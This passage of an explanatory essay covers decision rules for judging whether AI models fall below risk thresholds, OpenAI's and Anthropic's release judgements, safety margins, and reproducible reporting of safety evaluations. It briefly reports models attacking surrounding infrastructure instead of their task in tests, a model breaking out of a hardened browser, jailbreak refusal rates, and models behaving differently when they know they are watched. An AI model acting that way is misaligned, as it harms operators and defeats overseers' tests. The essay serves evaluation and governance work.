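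Two teams can also repeat the protocol, with the same hours, tools and level of expertise, and compare which weaknesses they find. Suppose one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The teams together found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams worked independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

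## Deciding whether a model is below a risk threshold

A release decision depends on both the test results and the rule for interpreting them. Two developers with identical results can reach opposite decisions if one releases a model only with proof that it is safe, while the other releases it unless there is proof that it is dangerous.

### The same result under three rules

The model that gave 12 harmful answers in 600 trials has an observed rate of 2%. If the limit is 3%, the model passes when the developer compares only this estimate with the limit, but fails when the exact 95% upper bound, about 3.2%, has to be below the limit. The second rule works like a guard band in manufacturing. The developer has to show that the model is below the limit, and an unclear result counts against release.

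Under the opposite rule, the developer holds a model back only if the exact 95% lower bound is above 3%. For 12 in 600, the lower bound is about 1.2%, so the model passes. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the release, such as a regulator or the developer's own safety team, and an unclear result counts in favour of release.

| Rule for release | Most harmful answers in 600 that still allow it | Chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 2% | Chance of releasing a model with a true rate of 4% |
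|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 3% | 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| Estimate below 3% | 17 | 94% | 8% |
| Lower bound not above 3% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Under the strictest rule, the developer almost never releases the dangerous model, but also blocks the safe one about two times out of three. The developer can block the safe model less often by running more trials. With about 1,600 trials, a model with a true rate of 2% has an 80% chance of passing the same rule.

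The rules also give developers different incentives for how many trials to run. Under the strictest rule, no model can pass with fewer than 99 trials, even if it gives no harmful answers. Under the most lenient rule, a small test helps the developer. With only 20 trials, it would take three harmful answers to hold a model back, so a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would have a 68% chance of release.

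*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends considering the precautionary principle for the higher levels of risk. Under this principle, if an action may cause severe harm and scientists don't agree that it is safe, the people who propose it have to show that it isn't harmful. The principle doesn't specify how strong their evidence has to be.

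### What the costs of the two errors imply

The required strength depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. If the developer releases the model, the expected loss is q times the cost of a false negative. If it waits, the expected loss is (1 − q) times the cost of a needless delay. Release is the better choice when

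q × (cost of a false negative) < (1 − q) × (cost of a needless delay)

Writing L for the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a needless delay, this becomes

q / (1 − q) < 1/L

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. If a false negative is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release the model only if those odds are below 1 to 100. This is a probability below 1/101, so the developer has to be slightly more than 99% sure that the model is below the threshold. Being 95% sure is enough only if L is less than 19, and few people would say that helping someone make a biological weapon is less than 19 times as bad as launching a product late.

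The probability q is a degree of belief, so it depends on what the evaluator thought before the test. One evaluator might be certain that the true rate is either 2% (safe) or 4% (unsafe). Twelve harmful answers in 600 are 45 times as likely at 2% as at 4%. If she started with even odds of danger, she now puts them at 1 to 45 and wouldn't release the model at L = 100. Her colleague, who started with odds of 1 to 3 because the previous version was safe, reaches 1 to 135 and would release it. A third evaluator, who started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, ends up at about 1 to 10, because that starting belief put a 97% probability on a rate above the limit.

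The main objection to the formula is that there is no agreement on L or the prior odds. A developer can estimate the sales it would lose from a month's delay, but most of the harm from a false negative would fall on other people, and estimates of that harm could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Delay can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so a needless delay could leave some flaws unrepaired. Kasirzadeh calls for ways to hold developers responsible for accurate risk assessments, particularly to prevent false negatives. If these made a developer pay for more of the harm, its own L would be closer to society's.

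A very high L also requires more certainty than a single test can give. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the team's elicitation was so poor that the test gives no information about the model, and that in this case the model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The probability that the model is unsafe then can't fall below 0.5%, or odds of about 1 to 200, no matter how many trials it passes. A developer with L = 1,000 could never release a model based on that test alone. The developer would need a second test with different methods, or safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous.

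A developer can also release a model with extra safeguards instead of delaying it. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, the developer has wasted some engineering work and blocked some requests. Suppose this is a tenth as bad as a needless delay. If L is 100 for a delay, it is then 1,000 for safeguards, and the developer should add them unless it is 99.9% sure that they are unnecessary. Evidence that is too weak to justify a delay can therefore still justify adding safeguards.

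### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

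In an inspector's terms, Astra was in the uncertainty zone. OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak statement by itself, since no finite test can completely rule out a rare or hidden ability. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how low the probability of the ability would have to be before OpenAI considered it ruled out. At L = 100, that probability would be about 1%. OpenAI had placed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level rather than Critical, but didn't say in the announcement how sure it was.

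The company then collected more evidence, as a supplier might after an inconclusive measurement. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, the company had concluded that it did (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system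 from an ordinary account.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can carry out such attacks. But the threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system without saying how many would be enough. This ambiguity matters little for a positive finding, because if OpenAI was wrong to designate Astra as Critical, the result was some unnecessary protection and delay.

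The release decision carried more risk. After deciding that Astra was above the capability threshold, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. It believed they did and released the model on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

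*Path to Astra* doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low, or how many tests produced the zero. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse isn't the chance that a real attack would succeed, because classifiers and monitoring add further protection. However, the main false negative to avoid is now wrongly judging that all the layers together are good enough, and OpenAI gave no numerical limit, confidence level or margin for that judgement. OpenAI did act cautiously, at first letting only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber functions. It also expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

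### Anthropic and Claude Opus 5.5

Most of Anthropic's judgements on Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September 2026, were negative, so a mistake would more often be a false negative. The company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with making new ones. According to the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

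The argument about CB-2 is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Even one such weakness can be good evidence that a model is below the threshold. If a weapons project needs ten steps and the model reliably fails at one, a high average score doesn't make it capable of the project. But a user who can do that step could still get dangerous help with the other nine.

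Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss a large increase in capability that builds up over several models. If every new model is 15% more capable than its predecessor, each step looks small, and some may be too small to distinguish from noise in the test, but after five steps the capability has doubled. The developer should therefore also compare new models with a fixed older one.

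Anthropic does give a number for research acceleration, reporting that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development. That wording fits the lenient rule, because failing to show that acceleration is above 2× does not establish that it is below 2×. The executive summary gives neither a range for the measured acceleration nor a confidence level.

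*Section 2*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a wide range of measured accelerations, from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on the date at which the analysts split the trend. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It traced the gains to advances by human researchers and found that early claims of large AI-driven gains didn't hold up. It also noted that the measurement reflected models older than Mythos Preview, and that a productivity gain of about four times does not speed up progress by the same factor. Those may be good reasons, but they mean that the decision depended on a judgement about causes and very little on the limit of 2.

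METR later estimated the overall speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times, a range that also includes 2. The part due to AI could be much smaller. But a developer with only that range to go on would pass if the rule required proof that the speed-up was above 2 to fail it, and would fail if the rule required proof that the speed-up was below 2 to pass it.

Anthropic adds that external testing gave findings consistent with its own. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR says it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The testing is therefore useful support, but it did not check the 2× limit.

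In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR observes that the company's models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would disagree would be 17%. A larger survey would lower that bound, but colleagues who use the same models for the same kind of work could still all make the same mistake. Zvi makes a similar complaint in *Claude Opus 5* about a July 2026 model, for which he thinks Anthropic was "going on vibes".

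### Buffers and safety margins

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety buffer. As Kasirzadeh describes it, the company had to test a model after every fourfold increase in the computing power used to train it. Unlike a guard band, this kind of buffer allows for the model becoming more capable before the next test. Kasirzadeh wanted a larger buffer, so that developers would put models in a higher risk class at a lower estimated risk.

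In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for models above a dangerous capability level. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was above that level, though it hadn't established that it was. OpenAI followed the same reasoning in its decision of August 2026.

Anthropic has since changed the consequences of reaching some of its thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the 2026 version of the policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The policy also recommends that, at certain thresholds, developers across the industry give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This would put the burden of proof on developers,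 but Anthropic doesn't commit to it unconditionally.

For Opus 5.5, the company chose what it calls a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. As with a guard band, the extra protection has a drawback, because a wider margin also stops more legitimate users. The company doesn't state the margin's width in the executive summary.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written under Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, goes further by requiring all developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). The margin must allow for the possibility that a model's capabilities will improve after the assessment, that the tests understated them, and that people will get around the safeguards. Developers must also explain how they make the decision,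 divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. They decide before putting a model on the market, and if the risk isn't acceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again.

The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. For example, if the limit is a 50% success rate on 100 independent hacking tasks, and better tools have typically raised earlier models' success rates by up to 15 points after release, the developer could lower its working limit to 35%. It would also have to allow for chance. If it required the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate to be below 35%, the model would pass only if it succeeded at 26 tasks or fewer. That is 24 points below the original limit, and running more trials wouldn't reduce the 15 points that allow for future improvement.

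The table compares OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September, the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card and the Code.

| Judgement or rule | Numerical limit | Confidence level | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra's cyber capabilities | None, only a description | None | No stated size, but stricter controls before there was proof |
| Anthropic: help with new chemical or biological weapons | None | None | None for the threshold |
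| Anthropic: research acceleration | 2× | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None, developers set their own criteria | None | Required, with no fixed size |

### How much of industrial practice carries over

Both companies follow several practices familiar to quality engineers. They describe a limit in advance and attach consequences to it. When the evidence is unclear, they have sometimes treated the model as if it were over the limit, and OpenAI looked for better evidence before making its final decision.

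In industry, a margin's size is calculated, and so is how often decisions made with it will be wrong. An AI developer can't calculate either when its limit is described only in words.

The developer also sets the risk threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. In manufacturing, the customer usually agrees to the tolerance and can reject the part. The people a dangerous model could harm have no such role, except through regulators.

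A manufacturer can't change the tolerance on its own after measuring the part, but AI developers can revise their thresholds at any time. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes changes to the thresholds for automated research and new weapons. In a young field, a developer should correct a badly chosen threshold. But a model below one version's threshold may be above another's, so the reader has to check whether the model or the threshold has changed.

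*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The limits in these policies were usually vague. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and some policies have changed since.

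Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder for outsiders to show that a company has broken a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk than a promise to keep risk below 3%.

### Numbers or judgement

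The strongest argument against qualitative judgement is that it hides the error rate. If a developer says that a model is "unlikely" to be dangerous, nobody can tell whether that means a 20% or a 1% chance, and at L = 100 neither would be low enough for release. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of the company's model Fable 5 as "very low". In September, Anthropic described the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) as "low". Readers can see that the wording changed, but they can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

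Describing likelihood in words also makes it hard to check how pieces of evidence combine. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but in each of the four claims supporting that conclusion, it calls such misalignment just "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each line of evidence alone would move a reader from even odds of such misalignment to 1 to 4, and the four are independent, together they would move the reader to 1 to 256. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way when they know they are being watched, the odds could stay near 1 to 4.

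But a number can suggest precision that the evidence lacks. A limit of "no more than a doubling" of novices' success in the laboratory would have looked rigorous, but the interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues was too wide to show whether the models were above or below that limit. Kasirzadeh also criticises the figures in Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, for lacking a clear justification. A company could argue for a higher figure simply to put its model in a lower risk class.

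A limit set as a score on a particular test becomes useless once every new model exceeds it, as happened with Anthropic's autonomy tests. Experts can also notice things that a score leaves out. According to Zvi, Anthropic says Opus 5 is weaker at biology than its scores suggest because it wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges the size of tasks.

Experts may also agree with a verdict for reasons that the developer hasn't published. In *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Mahajan accepts Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risk for Opus 5 but finds "serious rigor issues" in its argument for them. Such agreement is some evidence that the verdict is right, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to rely on the published argument. Experts also may not agree about a model that differs more from its predecessors.

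Developers could keep the verbal threshold and add a numerical rule for when to act. For instance, OpenAI could have decided beforehand that a model would count as Critical if it could exploit half of all flaws like the 20 in its V8 test. At 95% confidence, 5 or fewer successes would show that a model was below that limit, 15 or more would show that it was above, and 6 to 14 would be inconclusive. Publishing such a wide inconclusive range would be awkward, but the uncertainty exists even if the developer doesn't set a number. Setting one would have required OpenAI to decide in advance how to treat a model that scored 10.

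## Reporting a result that others can weigh and repeat

A rule that a developer sets in advance protects other people only if they can check whether the developer followed it, and a percentage alone isn't enough for that. A model's harm rate is 2% if it gives 1 harmful answer in 50 (exact 95% interval 0.1% to 10.6%), 12 in 600 (1.0% to 3.5%) or 200 in 10,000 (1.7% to 2.3%). A reader needs the counts to calculate the interval, pick another confidence level or combine the result with someone else's.

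### A minimum report

The table shows a completed short report for the model that gave 12 harmful answers in 600. The details are invented, except for the counts and the intervals.

| Item | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 4% of requests like these get a harmful answer (limit set before the test) | Whether the evidence supports this claim or only a weaker one |
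| Estimand | Share of English requests for help with fraud that get a usable answer on the first try | Whether the test measured what the decision depends on |
| Exact counts | 12 harmful answers, 588 others, none left out | The percentage and the interval |
| Unit of analysis | One request, with no rewordings of other requests | Whether the trials are independent |
| Answers per item | One, at the default temperature | Whether repeated answers make the sample look larger than it is |
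| Interval and method | 1.0% to 3.5% (exact, two-sided, 95%); one-sided upper bound 3.2% | The arithmetic, and whether the method suits rare events |
| Harness | Code, system prompt, tools, length limit and grader; grader matched human readers on 194 of 200 answers | Whether another team gets the same result with the same setup |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for 40 hours, using 100 separate requests | Whether a more determined user might get more |
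| Model version | Exact identifier, test dates, released safeguards switched on | Whether people are using the model that the team tested |
| Other tests run | A pilot with an earlier system prompt: 5 harmful answers in 100 | Whether the team picked its best result |

The claim needs its own line because readers easily take a result to mean more than it does. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a score on a test, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. A count of 12 in 600 supports a descriptive claim. To call the model safe enough, the developer has to add a limit and justify it, and a reader may accept the count but dispute the limit.

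They also list several versions of a system that a team might have tested, including an unfinished checkpoint, a version with weakened refusals and the product as released. The right version to test depends on the claim. A test of the released product, with its filters on, is good evidence about what ordinary users will get but poor evidence about what the model could do for someone who stole its parameters and removed the filters.

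Developers have the least incentive to fill in the last line. In the example, the pilot's rate of 5% is above the limit, and it may be closer to what some users will see if business customers can replace the system prompt with their own. Leaving out tests can also make the stated confidence level too high. If a model is exactly at the limit and has a 5% chance of passing each test, a team that runs ten independent tests and reports only the best has about a 40% chance of reporting a pass.

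### What the Claude 2 card left out

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 gave exact counts but not the more useful rate. As Kaur notes, 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers (five per prompt) did.

A reader can still put limits on the rate per answer. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all answers. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses. If that means two or three harmful answers out of five, the four prompts produced between 5 and 18 harmful answers, or 0.3% to 1.1%. These limits account for the missing count but not for statistical uncertainty.

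Even the total wouldn't be enough to calculate that uncertainty, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Suppose each of the four prompts had a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other 324 had no chance. The correlation within prompts would then be about 0.5 and the design effect about 3, so the 1,640 answers would be only as informative as about 550 independent ones. Anthropic could have given readers enough to calculate both the total and the uncertainty by reporting six numbers: how many prompts had no harmful answers, how many had one, and so on up to five.

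### What developers have disclosed

The Claude 2 card was better than most in this respect. In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. That must be the Claude 2 result, since the card is among the nine and gives both. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were. Kaur intends to publish the full audit separately, so outsiders can't yet check how she classified each result. The review also doesn't cover anything from the past year and a half.

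Some newer disclosures are better. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, so anyone can calculate the interval. It also gave the token limit. METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the scoring rule behind each. AISI and METR are outside testers, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also credit a developer, Anthropic, with committing to public risk reports with as few redactions as possible and with giving outside reviewers a private version. Anthropic also used a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents for one evaluation to make it reproducible.

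The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 meets only part of the list. It identifies the model and states a claim for each threshold, but gives no interval for the research acceleration that Anthropic measured. The full card may contain more. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra similarly omits the number of tests behind its finding that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. With 20 tests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attacks would be 14%, and with 2,000 it would be 0.15%.

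Other measures have got worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. They call the general pattern an "evidential inversion" because researchers can usually rerun a test of image recognition, while a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons may come with only a paragraph of prose. They based their ranking of claims by reproducibility on judgement rather than measurement, but Kaur's review found the same shortage of detail.

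Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each type of harm whenever a test finds no failures. It includes the counts, the correlation between related trials, an interval that accounts for that correlation, the smallest difference the test could detect, and how often the method elicits harm from dangerous models and from acceptable ones. In the last field, which is for harms too rare for any practical test, the developer would state that finding no failures can't establish safety and name the other evidence it relies on.

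Few developers have measured how often their methods work on dangerous or acceptable models, so Kaur is too optimistic when she says that they already hold the data for every field. The template has no fields for the model's exact version, the harness settings or the tests that a team ran but left out of its report. For the omitted tests, she separately recommends that developers register their categories, sampling plans and decision criteria in advance. A developer that found all 22 fields too much could start with the counts and the number of answers per item, which take no extra work to report.

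### Which requirements are binding

Among the main proposals, only the EU's rules are binding. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Providers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. Signatories accept both the safety margins and Appendix 3, which requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is true of the test itself), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility.

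The Code uses "reproducibility" to mean getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A second team could meet that standard by rerunning the first team's files, along with any mistakes in them. The requirement for external validity partly makes up for this, but Appendix 3 sets no minimum number of trials. Signatories also send their evidence mainly to the EU's AI Office, so they can comply without giving the public enough information to repeat any evaluation.

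In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Even a final version would be voluntary, and it would cover only automated benchmarks, which leaves out human trials and most red-teaming. A separate draft on uplift followed in November, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term.)

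The benchmark draft's three practices on results are to analyse them statistically, share details and data, and qualify the claims. Princeton University researchers supported all three in their comments, especially the release of transcripts, which the draft describes as an emerging practice. In transcripts from a simulated customer-service test, they found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the overall scores would not have revealed. They also wanted the final version to warn that a single run can't establish that an agent is reliable.

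Another American standard is hard to assess. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the government had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its metrics. Unless that changes, a reader who hears that a model did well under the framework won't know what the model did.

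In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed rules for safety claims about frontier models in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list each claim with its scope, its uncertainties and the materials needed to check it. They would publish those materials if it were safe to do so, and otherwise a confidential panel would examine them. If even that were impossible, the authors could mention the claim as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. Reviewers would also flag numerical claims without a measure of uncertainty. The first year would require only a longer checklist. The panel would start in the second year with at most five papers, and sanctions would follow in the third.

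| Requirement | Status | Whom it binds | Who would see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU | Mainly the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary to sign | Signatories | Mainly the AI Office |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Nobody | Whomever the evaluator chooses |
| NeurIPS proposal | Proposal | Nobody yet; authors who submit papers, if NeurIPS adopts it | The public or a confidential panel |

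An obvious weakness of the NeurIPS proposal is its limited reach, because developers publish system cards on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to the conference because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but it is less convincing for release decisions. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level, while a conference takes months to review a paper. The proposal would probably do more to improve the research that developers cite than the claims they make at release.

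### How openness can spoil a test

Publishing everything about a test would make it easiest to repeat, but can also make it worthless, because items on the internet end up in training data. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, but on a well-known test it has learned to refuse half of the items it would otherwise have answered harmfully. Its measured rate on that test is 2.5%, so it would probably pass a limit of 4% if the test were large. Every other team that uses the same items will also get about 2.5%, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look more trustworthy. A model that has read about a test may also recognise it and behave differently.

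The second danger is that the details help attackers. A full report on a successful jailbreak contains a working jailbreak. A realistic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs a protocol and a marking scheme, and a novice can learn from a good marking scheme which steps matter and what a correct answer looks like. But secrecy is also convenient for a developer with a weak result, so a claim that details are too dangerous to release needs checking. Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors would have to justify secrecy in writing, and the panel could overrule them.

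### Partial remedies

An evaluator can keep the test items secret and run the test itself. NIST began such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data in a sequestered environment, which reduces the risk that models have trained on the test. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that outside researchers can contribute data sets, and that the first tasks are for models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. None of these tasks tests dangerous abilities, so AITE is so far a trial of the method. NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance in other uses.

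DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes, is a test closer to the risks in system cards. Scale AI developed it with CAISI (now CAISSI) and kept the questions private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy head explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best were right about 67% of the time. Outsiders can't verify that figure. But Scale also found that models usually answered questions that they themselves had identified as potentially dual-use, and another team could look for the same behaviour with its own questions.

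Secret items don't stay secret indefinitely. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every item during the test and must be bound by a rule not to keep them. Scores also reveal information about the items. A developer that submits ten versions and keeps the best one is choosing partly by luck, like a team that tries ten harnesses on the same items. The host can limit submissions and replace items regularly, but it must keep some old items in use to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the items. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items, such as the hacking task whose instructions gave the wrong file name.

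Giving trusted evaluators confidential access solves that problem. They can read the items, rerun the test and try their own harness to find out whether a disagreement comes from chance, the items or the setup. But not all evaluators with access would do this. In the NeurIPS proposal, a panel of five to seven people would examine the most sensitive materials and publish a statement on whether the evidence is adequate. This would be a review, and would become a replication only if somebody also reran the test. AISI did run its own attack simulations on Claude Mythos Preview, which gave independent evidence about the model's hacking ability but didn't check Anthropic's measurements.

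The public still has to trust the evaluators, and few qualified people have no ties to the developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years, which would help make evaluators independent but shrink the pool further.

A developer can also publish the method without the items, describing how the writers chose topics, what instructions they had, how hard the items were and how the grader scored answers. A second team could then write 600 new items and test the same claim. A similar rate would be more convincing than a rerun of the original items, because the two teams wouldn't share any faulty items. But if the rates differed, it would be hard to tell whether the items or the harness was the cause.

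Where the items aren't hazardous, releasing a random sample would help others find faulty ones. If 30 of 600 items are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The team would have to stop using those 60 in later tests. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A trusted evaluator given the file later could then confirm it was the one used in the original test.

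| Arrangement | Same team repeats the test | Another team reruns it with the same items | Another team tests the claim with its own items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Yes, but new models may know the items | Yes, with the same problem | Yes |
| Sequestered items | Yes, if the host does it | No, unless the host shares them | Yes, if the claim and estimand are public |
| Trusted evaluators | Yes | Yes, in confidence | Yes, if they have access to the model |
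| Method without items | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column also depends on access to the model, and a developer may withdraw the tested version or forbid attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour. If a team has to test a different version and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the difference comes from its method or from a change in the model.

Some materials may be too dangerous even for confidential review. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a working harness for testing a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under their rule, the developer could say it had run the test, but could not use the result to claim that the model is below a threshold. The rule is strict, because the developer may be right and have no safe way to prove it. But readers could not tell that developer from one whose test was badly designed, and the rule gives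 both developers a reason to find an evaluator they can show the materials to.
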